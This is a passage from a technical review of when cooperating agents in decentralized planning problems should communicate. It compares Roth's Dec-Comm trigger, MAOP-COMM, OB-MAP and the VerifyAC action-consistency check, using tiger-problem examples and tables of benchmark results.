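Each agent builds this tree without using what it heard, so all the agents compute the same tree. If they apply the same fixed rule to it, they all choose the same joint action. Knowing the joint action also lets them keep the tree up to date, because the effect of an observation depends on what the whole team did. For example, sounds carry no information about the tiger if either agent has just opened a door. If agents acted on private observations, neither would know whether its teammate had opened a door, and their trees would soon differ.

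Keeping only the average of the possible joint beliefs can lead to bad choices, although it is simpler. In an example from Roth, action A is best when a state's probability is below 0.25 or above 0.75, and action B is best in between. Suppose the pooled observations would put the probability at either 0.1 or 0.9. Action A is best in both cases, but the average is 0.5, so agents that relied on it would choose B.

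### Choosing one joint action

To choose a joint action, each agent applies a rule called Q-POMDP. It first calculates the value of each joint action a at each possible joint belief b:

Q(b, a) = Σ R(s, a) b(s) + γ × Σ Pr(o | a, b) V(b′)

The first sum is the expected immediate reward. The second is the expected future reward, where b′ is the joint belief after the agents observe o, and V(b′) is the value of following the free-communication plan from there. The discount factor γ is 0.9 in the tiger problem. The agent then averages Q over the leaves of the tree, weighting each leaf by its probability, and picks the joint action with the highest average.

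Roth gives these values for the four-leaf tree:

| Joint action | Average value |
|---|---|
| Both listen | 29.200 |
| Both open the same door | 10.081 |
| One opens a door, the other listens | −20.919 |
| They open different doors | −74.919 |

The agents therefore listen again. Other fixed rules would also keep them coordinated. They could act on the most likely leaf, take a vote across the leaves weighted by probability, or choose the action with the best worst case. Q-POMDP chooses the action with the highest expected reward, but calculates that reward as if the agents will share everything from the next step onwards.

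### Testing whether a message would change the action

Private observations enter the decision only through the communication trigger. At each step, an agent does the following:

1. It finds the best joint action on the full tree. The team will take this action if nobody sends a message.
2. It removes every leaf that conflicts with its own unshared observations and rescales the remaining probabilities. The whole team would have this smaller tree if the agent sent those observations.
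3. It finds the best joint action on the smaller tree.
4. It compares the values of the two actions on the smaller tree, and sends its observations if the difference is greater than the cost of a message.

The agent evaluates both actions on the smaller tree because it has made its observations whether or not it reports them. If both trees lead to the same action, the difference in value is zero and the agent stays silent.

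Suppose agent 1 listens once and hears the tiger on the left. Two leaves remain, one for each sound agent 2 might have heard. Agent 1's own belief in "left" is 0.7, so opening the right door has an expected immediate reward of 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = −1. In Roth's figures, the fresh start after opening a door adds 25.081, for a total of 24.081. Listening still has a value of 29.200 because the problem is symmetrical. A message would not change the action, so agent 1 stays silent.

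The agents listen again, and agent 1 hears a second "left". The full tree now has 16 leaves, of which four are consistent with what agent 1 heard:

| Agent 2 heard | Probability | Joint belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|
| Left twice | 0.43 | 0.967 |
| One of each, in either order | 0.42 | 0.845 |
| Right twice | 0.15 | 0.5 |

On the full tree, listening is still the best action. On the smaller tree, opening the right door is worth 34.219 (9.138 immediately and 25.081 later), and listening is worth 32.758 (−2 immediately and 34.758 later). Agent 1 therefore sends its two observations if a message costs less than the difference, 1.461.

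This limit depends on the value of a fresh start, which is inconsistent in the thesis. Roth's figures for coordination errors, such as −83.62 for opening different doors, imply a value of 16.38 rather than 25.081. Solving the problem with the stated rewards and discount factor also gives 16.38. With that value, the gain from a message falls to about 0.70, so agent 1 would stay silent if a message cost 1, although opening the door would still be better than listening.

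### When the teammate heard something else

Agent 2 applies the same test at the same time. If it also heard "left" twice, both agents send their observations, the tree shrinks to a single leaf with a joint belief of 0.967, and they open the right door. If agent 2 heard "left" once and "right" once, its observations cancel out, so it stays silent and both agents open the right door based on agent 1's report.

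If agent 2 heard "right" twice, its own test favours opening the left door, so it sends its observations too. The four observations cancel out, the joint belief returns to 0.5 and the agents keep listening. If only agent 1 had reported, the team would have opened the right door, with an expected immediate reward of −15 instead of the −2 for listening.

Agent 2 would correct the team even if it received agent 1's message before finishing its own test. An agent that receives a message removes the leaves that conflict with it and restarts the test. After agent 1's message, the team would open the right door by default, and agent 2's observations would change that action to listening. One message can therefore prompt another, so the agents must wait a fixed period before acting. The exchange always ends because an agent sends all its unshared observations at once and then has nothing left to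 send in that step.

Agents are guaranteed to choose the same joint action only if every message arrives. Suppose agent 1 reports two "lefts" but the report is lost. Agent 1 then opens the right door while agent 2, which still has the full tree, keeps listening. Under agent 1's belief, the expected immediate reward is about −8.1, compared with +9.1 if they had opened the door together.

### Results in three test problems

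Roth compared a team using the trigger with two others. One shared every observation at every step. In the other, each agent sent its unshared observations at random, slightly more often than under the trigger. All three teams used Q-POMDP to choose actions. The table gives the average discounted reward over 20,000 trials, with no deduction for messages. Trials lasted six steps in the tiger problems and ten in the broadcast problem.

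| Problem | Communication | Reward | Messages | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger, two agents** | Full | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
| | Trigger | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| | Random | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |
| **Tiger, three agents** | Full | −3.00 | 15 | 15 |
| | Trigger | −4.93 | 1.78 | 5.01 |
| | Random | −7.07 | 2.83 | 6.69 |
| **Broadcast channel** | Full | 5.23 | 18 | 18 |
| | Trigger | 5.23 | 7.62 | 9.46 |
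| | Random | 5.26 | 7.74 | 15.35 |

A team that listened at all six steps of the tiger problem would score −9.37. Relative to that score, the two-agent team with the trigger achieved 89% of the improvement from full communication with 18% of the messages. A team that communicated at random achieved 44%. The trigger and random teams sent about the same number of observations, so the trigger's advantage came from when it sent them. The trigger would also beat full communication overall if the message cost were above about 0.22.

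Rewards varied less from trial to trial with the trigger than with full communication (standard deviations of 19.79 and 27.88, respectively). With full communication, the team can open a door after a single pair of matching observations. A team using the trigger always listens at least twice, so it opens the wrong door less often but takes longer to reach the treasure.

In the three-agent version, each agent hears correctly with probability 0.65. Even if the agents pool their observations, opening a door after one step is justified only when all three observations match. The trigger achieved 70% of the possible improvement with 12% of the messages.

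The broadcast problem is less informative about the trigger. Two agents share a channel that can carry one message at a time, and the team earns 1 for each message that gets through. New messages reach the first agent's queue with probability 0.9 per step and the second's with probability 0.1. If both agents transmit at once, neither message gets through, and each agent detects the collision with probability 0.9. Roth concedes that giving these agents a separate channel for coordination may make little sense, but included the problem because it is a common benchmark. Random communication scored slightly higher than the trigger, so timing evidently mattered little here. The trigger's only clear benefit over random communication was sending 38% fewer observations.

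Other evidence supports checking whether communicating would change the team's action. *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication* (Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, 2009) describes earlier experiments by Emery-Montemerlo with a related planner. One trigger sent a message when communicating would change the agents' plan, and another when it would raise the expected reward by enough. The two triggers led to similar rewards and similar numbers of messages, and both did much better than communicating on a fixed schedule.

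### How the trigger copes with noisier observations

Roth deliberately chose a hearing accuracy of 0.7. At that level, one matching pair of observations is enough for a team with full communication to open a door, but a single observation is not enough to make an agent send a message. The results might differ at other levels of accuracy.

Williamson, Gerding and Jennings (2009) tested Roth's trigger in *Reward Shaping for Valuing Communications During Multi-Agent Coordination*, running 20,000 six-step simulations of the tiger problem at each of several noise levels, from perfect hearing to pure guesswork. On average, the trigger earned 53% of what full communication earned. When more than about 35% of observations were wrong, its average reward was negative.

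Their own method earned 84%. Each agent measures how far its belief has moved since the last exchange, and uses that distance to estimate how likely its teammates are to choose the same joint action. The agent then values each joint action as a mixture of two cases, one in which the team coordinates and one in which the teammates act at random. As its belief moves further from the last shared one, the agent places less value on actions that depend on close coordination and more on sending a message.

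This method also sent up to 30% fewer messages, even though each message took a turn. Agents using Roth's trigger could communicate and act in the same step, which should have given them an advantage. Williamson and colleagues attribute their result to the free-communication plan, which ignores message cost. The comparison covers only one small problem, but it suggests that Roth's results at a single noise level are too favourable.

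### The price of ignoring private observations

Without messages, a team that uses Q-POMDP never opens a door in the tiger problem. The tree gains new leaves at every step, but it is equally likely to favour either side, so the average belief stays at 0.5 and opening a door is always worth 10.081. Q-POMDP always values listening more because it assumes that the agents will pool everything they have heard at the next step. Without messages they never do, so they keep listening. With a discount factor of 0.9, listening forever is worth −2 / (1 − 0.9) = −20, below the 29.200 that Q-POMDP assigns to listening after the first step.

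The same assumption affects the trigger. When an agent compares opening a door now with listening again, the value of listening includes the benefit of free messages later. This overstates the value of staying silent. An agent may therefore wait when the cost of a message slightly exceeds its estimated benefit, although the next message will have the same cost.

Wu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having agents agree on a rule instead of a single joint action. The rule assigns an action to each history an agent might have, and each agent applies it to its own history. This lets agents respond to what they have seen without sending a message, while still knowing how their teammates will decide. But they must choose the rule using only information they all have, so it also has to work for histories that a particular agent knows did not occur.

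Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2016), in *Observation-Based Multi-Agent Planning with Communication*, examined what agents gain by giving up this guarantee. They compared Wu and colleagues' planner with BaGa-S, in which each agent considers only histories that fit its own observations, and with their own planner, OB-MAP. In OB-MAP, an agent also plans from its own observations, but it allows for the fact that its teammates cannot see everything either. These are the average rewards over 100 steps when no messages were allowed:

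| Problem | Wu and colleagues' planner | BaGa-S | OB-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger, two agents** | −207.0 | −174.1 | −128.8 |
| **Meeting on a 3-by-3 grid** | 15.6 | 6.9 | 21.5 |
| **Mars rovers** | 43.5 | 110.0 | 141.9 |

Using private observations helped BaGa-S in the tiger and rover problems. In the grid problem, where agents must meet in one of two corners, BaGa-S did worse than the planner that guaranteed coordination. OB-MAP had the highest average in all three problems. Constant listening would score about −200 in the tiger problem, so agents can gain from acting on private evidence there despite the heavy penalties for a mismatch. Dec-Comm was not in this comparison, but it restricts agents more than any of these planners because they cannot use an observation until they have shared it.

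### Evidence that matters only in combination

An agent applying Roth's test considers only what its own observations would add, so it can miss a useful exchange. If both agents hear "left" at the first step, neither observation would change the action by itself, so both stay silent and listen again instead of opening the right door. This happens often, because the two agents hear the same thing 58% of the time. These missed exchanges account for most of the difference between 5.31 and 7.14 in the two-agent results.

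In the same situation, an exchange is worthwhile at any cost below 6.46 by Carlin and Zilberstein's calculation from the previous section, because that calculation includes what both agents would share. Roth's test, which is applied to a message from one agent, shows no gain.

In the tiger problem, the agents lose only a little time, because a second matching observation is usually enough to decide. In other problems, agents might never communicate. Suppose two agents each see a light that is equally likely to be red or green. The treasure is behind the left door if the lights match and behind the right door if they differ. An agent that sees a red light still gives each door a probability of 0.5, so reporting the light would not change the team's action. Neither agent would send the first message, even though two messages would reveal where the treasure is.

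The trigger also makes no use of silence. If messages cost very little, an agent that has heard the same thing twice will always report it, so when neither agent sends a message after the second step, each must have heard one "left" and one "right". The agents could then cut the tree from 16 leaves to four, all with a joint belief of 0.5, but Roth's algorithm keeps all 16. To make this inference in general, an agent would have to work out, for every history its teammate might have, whether the teammate would have sent a message. It would also have to consider what the teammate could infer from the agent's own silence, and all the agents would have to reach the same conclusions to keep their trees identical. Roth left this as an open problem.

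Agents report a biased sample of what they have seen, because they share evidence that would change the team's action but not evidence that supports it. After one agent reports something unusual, a teammate that saw the opposite will reply only if its own observations are enough to change the action back. Several agents might each have evidence too weak to prompt a reply, even though their combined evidence would outweigh the report. Roth notes that one can construct problems where this bias makes the trigger no better than random communication.

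### Keeping the tree to a manageable size

With two agents and two possible sounds, the tree grows fourfold at each step, reaching 1,024 leaves after five steps without a message and more than a million after ten. With three agents it grows eightfold at each step and reaches 32,768 leaves after five. After five steps, the two-agent tree shrinks to 32 leaves if one agent reports everything it has heard, and to a single leaf if both do. Opening a door in the tiger problem also resets the tree, because earlier sounds no longer matter. But an agent that hears "left" and "right" alternately will never have a reason to report, so the tree will keep growing. At the time, Roth considered the thesis's algorithms too demanding for real-world problems.

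One remedy is a particle filter, which replaces the full tree with a fixed number of randomly sampled histories. The agents must use synchronised random-number generators so they all draw the same sample. If an agent's actual history is missing from the sample, the agent gives more weight to sampled histories that resemble its own.

The sample has to be fairly large. With 500 particles, the two-agent team earned clearly less than with the exact tree. By chance, the sample sometimes contained too many histories in which both agents heard the same thing, and the team then occasionally opened a door after only one observation each. With 5,000 particles, the team's results were close to those with the exact tree. But in these six-step trials the exact tree never has more than 1,024 leaves when the agents make a decision, so a sample of 5,000 saves memory only in longer tasks. Wu and colleagues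 add that many problems may need a large number of particles, and that agents may communicate too much when the true joint belief is missing from the sample.

In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), agents send each other the joint action they would suggest, instead of their observations. A suggestion shows that the sender's belief lies in a certain range, so the receiver can discard the possibilities outside it. In the tiger problem, if agent 1 suggested opening the right door, agent 2 could infer that agent 1 had heard "left" clearly more often than "right", without agent 1 listing each sound. The agents then combine the remaining possibilities into an estimated joint belief and follow a plan made for a team with full communication. On several standard problems, this method performed about as well as full communication when the suggestions ruled out enough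 of the possible beliefs.

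## Speaking when an observation contradicts the shared expectation

Roth's agents cannot use an observation until they have shared it. In MAOP-COMM (multi-agent online planning with communication), the 2009 planner by Wu and colleagues, agents can act on an unshared observation by following a rule agreed in advance. They also communicate on a different trigger, when they observe something almost impossible under the team's shared model of events. Wu, Zilberstein and Chen presented the algorithm again in a 2011 journal article, *Online planning for multi-agent systems with bounded communication*.

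### One step of the algorithm

All agents keep an identical pool of joint histories, each with its probability and joint belief. As with Roth's tree, they build the pool without using their private observations. Some steps of the algorithm are random, so the agents start their random-number generators from the same seed to make the same choices.

At the start of a step, each agent expands the pool by adding every combination of observations the team might just have made. It then checks its own observation against the pool. If no agent communicates, each one searches for a joint policy, which assigns an action to every history in the pool. The value of a joint policy π is

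V(π) = Σ p(h) × Σ [π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)] × Q(b_h, a)

The first sum runs over the joint histories h and the second over the joint actions a. Agent i takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ with probability πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), and b_h is the joint belief that results from h. Q is the immediate reward plus an estimate of the future reward that assumes every agent will see the true state from the next step onwards. This is even more optimistic than Roth's assumption that agents will pool their observations.

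Trying every policy would take too long, so the search starts with a random action for each history and improves one agent's part at a time while holding the others fixed. V is then linear in that agent's probabilities, so a linear program finds the best values quickly. The search stops when no change to a single agent's part improves the policy, but the result may not be the best joint policy. The agents therefore repeat the search from several random starting points and keep the best result, breaking ties in a fixed order. Each agent then takes the action the policy gives for its own history.

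### Merging histories

The agents then shrink the pool. If several of an agent's possible histories lead to the same next action, the agents keep one at random and discard the rest. If an agent's real history is discarded, the agent uses the remaining one from then on. It stores its real observations separately, in case it has to report them.

Merging leaves each agent with at most one history per action. In a box-pushing problem with four actions and five observations, two agents keep at most 4 × 4 = 16 joint histories, which expand to at most 400 at the next step. Without merging, ten silent steps would produce 5²⁰ joint histories, or about 95 trillion.

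Wu and colleagues proved that merging does no harm if the merged histories have the same optimal plan for all remaining steps. Finding those plans would require solving the whole problem, so the algorithm compares only the next action. Histories with the same next action may still require different actions later.

The tiger problem shows how serious the error can be. After one round of listening, an agent should listen again whether it heard "left" or "right", so the algorithm merges the two histories. Suppose the random choice keeps "left" for both agents. The pool then contains a single joint history, with a joint belief of 0.845 that the tiger is on the left. With Roth's rewards, the best policy at the next step is for both agents to open the right door whatever they hear, even if both have heard "right" twice.

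### The inconsistency threshold

The trigger is meant to detect such errors. Agent i communicates if

max Σ O(oᵢ, o₋ᵢ | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) < ε

Here oᵢ is what agent i saw and o₋ᵢ is what its teammates might have seen. The expression is the probability of that combination of observations, starting from a joint belief b in the pool. Agent i takes the maximum over the joint beliefs that fit its stored history and over everything its teammates might have seen. If this maximum is below the threshold ε, the agent concludes that the pool is probably wrong.

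Suppose the pool is certain that agent 1 faces an empty square and agent 2 faces a wall, but agent 1 sees an opponent. In Wu and colleagues' grid soccer problem, a sensor gives the correct reading with probability 0.9 and each of ten wrong readings with probability 0.01. The table shows the result of the test with ε = 0.01, assuming the agents' sensor errors are independent. The second row uses the sensors from the box-pushing problem, which give each of four wrong readings with probability 0.025.

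| Situation | Highest probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer sensors, pool rules out what agent 1 saw | 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 | Communicate |
| Box-pushing sensors, pool rules out what agent 1 saw | 0.025 × 0.9 = 0.0225 | Stay silent |
| Soccer sensors, pool allows a 5% chance of it | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.009 ≈ 0.049 | Stay silent |

When one agent communicates, all the agents broadcast their actions and observations since the last exchange. They then replace the pool with the joint history that actually occurred and choose the best joint action for it.

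### What the threshold measures

An improbable observation is evidence that the team's model of its situation is faulty, but it does not show whether a message would improve the team's actions. An agent that speaks only when surprised may report an observation that makes no difference to the plan and stay silent about an unsurprising one that would change it.

In the tiger problem with Roth's hearing accuracy of 0.7, the trigger can never fire at ε = 0.01. Whatever an agent hears, its teammate might have heard the opposite, and that combination always has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is above ε. Agents would therefore never discover the merging error described above. They would also not report two "lefts" in a row, which Roth's agents do if the message cost is low enough.

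The test can also raise false alarms. In the soccer example, agent 1's sensor may have made an error. If the pool were always certain of the true state, every sensor error would trigger a message, and at least one of the two agents would make an error in 19% of steps. Wu (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, acknowledges that with noisy sensors it is hard to tell a faulty pool from a faulty observation. Uncertainty about teammates can also cause false alarms, because the test uses the probability of the whole team's observations, which falls as the number of things the teammates might have seen grows. A value of ε that suits two agents may therefore be too high for five.

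Wu nevertheless prefers this test to one based on the value of communication. An agent has to decide whether to communicate before it learns what its teammates know, so it can only predict the plan they would make afterwards, and often does so poorly. The consistency test doesn't require that prediction or a second plan. It also allows for everything the teammates might have observed, whereas tests of how far an agent's belief has moved since the last exchange assume that the teammates have learned nothing new.

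### Results on larger problems

Wu and colleagues compared MAOP-COMM with a 100-particle version of Roth's method, Dec-Comm. The exact version ran out of time and memory because agents were often silent for ten steps or more. In the grid problem, two robots try to spend as much time as possible in the same square of a 3-by-3 grid. In box pushing, two agents can each push a small box or earn much more by pushing a large one together. In soccer, two agents try to score against one opponent on a field of six or nine squares. The larger field has 16,131 states.

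The table gives average total rewards over 20 runs, with no deduction for messages. The percentages are the share of steps in which agents communicated. The silent team used MAOP-COMM without the trigger.

| Problem | Steps | Silence | MAOP-COMM | Dec-Comm with particles | Full communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid meeting** | 10 | 1.45 | 1.7 (8.0%) | 1.5 (64.5%) | 2.3 |
| | 100 | 15.3 | 17.1 (12.1%) | 14.9 (78.2%) | 24.7 |
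| **Box pushing** | 10 | 31.3 | 67.5 (10.5%) | 85.2 (67.9%) | 109.3 |
| | 100 | −16.0 | 442.0 (12.3%) | 296.5 (59.9%) | 880.5 |
| **Soccer, 2 by 3** | 10 | 131.5 | 139.0 (14.5%) | 131.8 (30.5%) | 154.1 |
| | 100 | 1,157.8 | 1,933.9 (15.4%) | 1,441.6 (30.8%) | 1,933.6 |
| **Soccer, 3 by 3** | 10 | 103.3 | 173.8 (24.0%) | 151.3 (53.9%) | 178.9 |
| | 100 | 803.6 | 1,679.5 (26.9%) | 1,044.4 (70.7%) | 1,808.2 |

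MAOP-COMM communicated far less than Dec-Comm in every row and earned more in all but one. In 100-step runs on the larger soccer field, it achieved 87% of the improvement that full communication made over silence, compared with 51% in box pushing and only 19% in the grid problem. Dec-Comm did slightly worse than silence in the grid problem despite communicating in 78% of steps.

The exception is box pushing over shorter runs, where Dec-Comm earned 26% more than MAOP-COMM over 10 steps, 136.8 against 99.3 over 20, and 233.3 against 230.5 over 50, although Wu and colleagues count the 50-step result as a win for MAOP-COMM. They explain that looking one step ahead works poorly here because agents must choose between several goals, and that a higher ε would have allowed more communication and raised the reward. Dec-Comm earned only 63 more points over 100 steps than over 50. Its particles may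 have become less accurate over time, but with 20 runs and no reported spread, chance could also explain part of the difference.

Wu and colleagues used a threshold of ε = 0.01 throughout to show that the method does not need extensive tuning. They left open how to set the threshold when messages have a known cost. The comparison does not isolate the trigger's effect, because the two teams also chose their actions differently. Roth found that even 500 particles were too few in the tiger problem, but in these tests Wu and colleagues saw no substantial gain in reward from using more than 100.

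### Postponing a message

If an agent detects an inconsistency while the channel is unavailable, it records that an exchange is due, and the team continues to plan from the old pool until communication is possible. The pool may be wrong, but every agent still has the same one, so the agents remain coordinated.

Wu tested this in the box-pushing problem with a channel that was randomly unavailable in some steps. When the channel was unavailable, one version of MAOP-COMM postponed its messages and another dropped them. As the channel became less reliable, the version that dropped messages communicated less and earned clearly less reward. For the version that postponed messages, reward and communication both rose until the channel was unavailable about 40% of the time, and then fell.

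One of Wu's explanations for why a worse channel could help is that new information can make agents abandon a good plan. For example, an agent about to push a small box may learn that its teammate is next to the large one. The two agents switch to the large box because their estimate of future reward is too optimistic, and then fail to finish the job. If this is right, some messages were harmful when they arrived on time, and a trigger based only on surprise cannot predict that harm.

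As with Roth's trigger, coordination is guaranteed only if every broadcast reaches the whole team. Wu's test did not put this guarantee at risk, because the channel either worked for both agents or for neither.

### Bringing the message cost back

MAOP-COMM does not account for message cost. Gasparini and colleagues included it in OB-MAP, the planner introduced in the previous section. Each OB-MAP agent keeps a private pool containing only histories that fit its own observations. To predict a teammate's action, an agent groups the histories that the teammate could not tell apart and finds the best action for the group. It then chooses its own best response. To limit memory use, it clusters similar histories and keeps a representative of each cluster.

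The agent estimates the value of an exchange as

V_c = Σ p_k × max Q(b_k, a) − C

where p_k is the probability of entry k, b_k is its joint belief and C is the message cost. After an exchange, the team could choose the best joint action for whichever entry was true. The agent communicates if V_c is greater than the expected value of continuing without an exchange.

Suppose agent 1 in Roth's version of the problem has heard the tiger on the left once. If agents look one step ahead, the future rewards cancel out and V_c is 4.46 − C, which matches Carlin and Zilberstein's calculation for this case.

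The estimate for silence is less accurate. With only two agents, every entry in agent 1's pool has a different history for agent 2, so none can be grouped. Agent 1 therefore predicts agent 2's action as if agent 2 knew the joint belief. It expects agent 2 to open the right door after hearing "left", so it values silence at about −5.5. In fact, agent 2 reasons in the same way and listens, so silence is worth −2. Under the rule, agent 1 would communicate at a message cost of up to about 10, although the message is worth 6.46. Gasparini and colleagues mention two other weaknesses: the true joint belief may be missing after clustering, and the rule omits what teammates would gain from the agent's own report.

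They compared the two planners over 100 trials of 100 steps. For MAOP-COMM, they simply subtracted the cost of its messages from its reward.

| Problem | Message cost | MAOP-COMM reward | MAOP-COMM exchanges | OB-MAP reward | OB-MAP exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger, two agents** | 0 | −62.9 | 24.5 | 207.3 | 36.3 |
| | 5 | −185.3 | 24.5 | −6.7 | 7.6 |
| **Meeting on a 3-by-3 grid** | 0 | 25.4 | 32.2 | 25.3 | 68.3 |
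| | 0.1 | 22.2 | 32.2 | 21.7 | 0.6 |
| **Mars rovers** | 0 | 150.9 | 15.5 | 284.6 | 30.9 |
| | 2 | 119.7 | 15.5 | 222.6 | 15.9 |

MAOP-COMM's agents did communicate in the tiger problem, so the threshold in this test was presumably well above 0.01. OB-MAP did much better in both the tiger and rover problems, and it communicated less as the message cost rose. In the tiger problem with a message cost of 5, its 7.6 exchanges raised its reward by 122 points compared with not communicating, after subtracting the message costs.

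Better planning accounts for much of OB-MAP's lead. In the rover problem, it led by 98 points when neither team could communicate and by 103 at a message cost of 2. In the grid problem, where agents must meet in one of two corners, the planners performed about equally well when they could communicate. At a message cost of 0.1, OB-MAP almost stopped communicating, but MAOP-COMM's 32 exchanges were still worth their cost, because its reward fell from 22.2 to 15.6 without any. OB-MAP relied less on messages because its agents could act on what they had seen without communicating first.

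## Checking that both agents will choose the same action

Gasparini and colleagues' agents earned more by acting on private observations, but nothing guaranteed that their actions would match. Kundu, Rafaeli and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, developed a trigger that guarantees matching actions while still letting agents use private observations. Each of two agents selects the joint action that looks best given everything it knows. Before acting, it checks whether its teammate is certain to select the same one. If so, the agents have action consistency, meaning that they will make the same choice even if their beliefs differ, and neither needs to send a message.

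### The three steps of VerifyAC

Kundu and colleagues call the check VerifyAC. The agents have a common history h, and each has since made observations that it has not shared. J(b, a) is the expected reward of joint action a under belief b. Agent 1 does the following:

1. It finds the joint action ā that maximises J on its own belief, which combines h with what it actually observed.
2. It goes through every observation agent 2 might have made. For each one, it works out the belief agent 2 would have, using only h and that observation, and finds the best joint action.
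3. It goes through every observation that, as far as agent 2 knows, agent 1 might have made, and finds the best joint action for each in the same way.

The check passes if ā is the best joint action in every case. In step 2, agent 1 has to leave out its own observations, because agent 2 does not have them. In step 3, it has to ignore which observation it actually made.

After several steps without communication, the agents have to consider whole sequences of observations. In the tiger problem, which has two possible sounds, each agent has 32 possible sequences after five steps, so agent 1 checks 64 cases in steps 2 and 3 of VerifyAC. Roth's tree has 1,024 leaves because it contains every pair of sequences. VerifyAC's list is much shorter, but it also grows exponentially.

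### A case that passes and a case that fails

A simplified tiger problem illustrates the check. Each agent can either listen or open the right-hand door, it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7, and only the immediate reward counts. Choosing different actions is never best, so the agents compare only two joint actions, both listening or both opening the door. In the first case, they have shared two "left" sounds, which puts the common belief in "left" at 0.845. In the second, they have shared nothing. In both cases, each agent then privately hears one more sound.

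| Common belief in "left" | Private sound | Agent's belief in "left" | Both open right | Both listen | Best joint action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.845** | Left | 0.927 | +14.9 | −2 | Open right |
| | Right | 0.7 | −1 | −2 | Open right |
| **0.5** | Left | 0.7 | −1 | −2 | Open right |
| | Right | 0.3 | −29 | −2 | Listen |

Suppose agent 1 hears "left" in the first case and chooses the joint action in which both agents open the door. Either agent would make the same choice whichever sound it heard, so the check passes and they open the door without exchanging a message.

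In the second case, agent 1 again prefers to open the door, but agent 2 would prefer to listen if it had heard "right". The check fails at step 2, and step 3 fails in the same way. If the agents acted anyway and agent 2 had heard "right", agent 1 would open the door alone, which is a joint action neither agent selected. Its expected reward is −46, compared with −2 if both had listened.

### Why the reasoning stops after three steps

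Agent 1 can stop after step 3, without considering what agent 2 thinks agent 1 thinks agent 2 will do. A fourth step would go through every observation agent 2 might have made, given the common history, as step 2 already does. A fifth would repeat step 3. Further steps add no new cases because each agent can build the lists of cases for steps 2 and 3 from the common history, and knows that its teammate can too.

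Agent 2 does the same calculations as agent 1, but with steps 2 and 3 swapped. Each agent's actual observation is also on the lists. The two agents' checks therefore always give the same result.

This also means that only the common history, not the agents' latest observations, determines whether the team communicates. In the second tiger case, the agents will exchange messages whatever they hear. In the first, they will stay silent whatever they hear, so their silence carries no information. With Roth's trigger, silence does carry information, but the agents don't use it.

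### Agents that agree without knowing it

In the second tiger case, the agents hear the same sound 58% of the time. When they do, they would select the same joint action, but neither could know this without a message, so the check still fails.

One agent may be certain that both agents' actions will match while the other is not. Suppose in the first case that agent 1 hears the last sound with accuracy 0.8 instead of 0.7. If it heard "right", its belief in "left" would fall to 0.576. Opening the door would then be worth −9.6, so agent 1 would prefer to listen. Agent 2 would still open the door after either sound.

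Now suppose agent 1 hears "left". After steps 1 and 2, it knows that both agents will choose to open the door. Agent 2 does not know this, because for all it knows, agent 1 may have heard "right". Agent 1 detects this in step 3 and sends its observation. The message only tells agent 2 that both will open the door, and changes neither agent's action.

Kundu and colleagues state that the three steps are necessary and sufficient for an agent to find action consistency where it exists. The steps are sufficient because the agents' real observations are among those checked. They prove necessity by arguing that an agent that skipped an observation might skip the one its teammate actually made. This makes all three steps necessary only for a guarantee that covers every possible observation and that both agents can verify. Agents can still select the same action by luck, and one agent can be sure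 that they will after only the first two steps.

### Sharing data until the check passes

If VerifyAC fails, an algorithm called EnforceAC determines who should send a message. Agent 1 sends some of its unshared observations in either of two situations:

- The observations it might have made do not all favour ā, so agent 2 cannot predict its choice.
- All of agent 2's possible observations favour one joint action, but it is not ā.

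If agent 2's possible observations favour different actions, agent 1 does not need to ask for a message, because agent 2 will find the same problem in its own step 3 and send one.

The second situation cannot arise on its own in the tiger example. The common belief is a weighted average of the beliefs an agent might have after hearing its next sound, so an action that is best for all of those beliefs is also best for the common belief. Two predictable agents must therefore favour the same action. This reasoning can fail if the team is rewarded for reducing uncertainty, as in Kundu and colleagues' experiments. An agent there may become more certain about its own surroundings whatever it observes, and so want to look elsewhere.

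After each message, the agents add the shared observations to the common history and repeat the check. They can share observations one time step at a time and stop as soon as the check passes. In the worst case they share everything, which gives them identical beliefs and, if they break ties the same way, the same best action.

EnforceAC does not consider message cost or how much harm a mismatch would do. In the second tiger case, the expected reward is about 1.2 if the agents share both sounds and −17.3 if each acts on its own belief. EnforceAC does not consider a third option, in which the agents agree to listen without sharing their sounds, for an expected reward of −2. This option is better than sharing if the message cost of the exchange is more than about 3.2.

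### Accepting a likely match

R-VerifyAC is a relaxed version that requires only some of the possible observations to favour ā. Let P₂(a) be the total probability, given the common history, of the observations by agent 2 that favour joint action a. P₁(a) is the same total for agent 1's own possible observations. Agent 1 stays silent if ā meets both of these conditions:

P₂(ā) is higher than for any other action, or P₂(ā) > 1 − ε

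P₁(ā) is higher than for any other action, or P₁(ā) > 1 − ε

The designer chooses ε, and a higher value lets the agents stay silent more often. At ε = 0.9, for example, an action needs a probability of only just over 0.1.

In the example where agent 1 has an accuracy of 0.8, agent 2 always favours opening the door, and agent 1 favours it with probability 0.71. If agent 1 hears "left", opening the door meets both conditions and agent 1 stays silent. If it hears "right", it prefers to listen. Agent 2 never favours listening, so that action doesn't meet both conditions and agent 1 sends its observation. The relaxed check avoids the unnecessary message 71% of the time without risking a mismatch.

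One agent's check can now pass while the other's fails. Both agents would reach the same verdict on any particular action, but they may have selected different ones. If agent 1 selects an action that passes and stays silent, there are three possible outcomes:

- Agent 2 selects the same action, and their choices match.
- Agent 2 selects an action that fails, so it sends a message and both agents check again.
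- Agent 2 selects a different action that also passes. Neither sends a message, and their choices do not match.

Kundu and colleagues prove that the third outcome is impossible when ε = 0. The same is true for any ε up to 0.5, because an action with a probability above one half is always the most likely one, so at most one action can pass. Mismatches become possible only when ε is above 0.5. In the second tiger case, listening and opening the door each have a probability of 0.5. At ε = 0.3 neither passes, so both agents send messages. At ε = 0.7 both pass, and the agents choose different actions without communicating 42% of the time.

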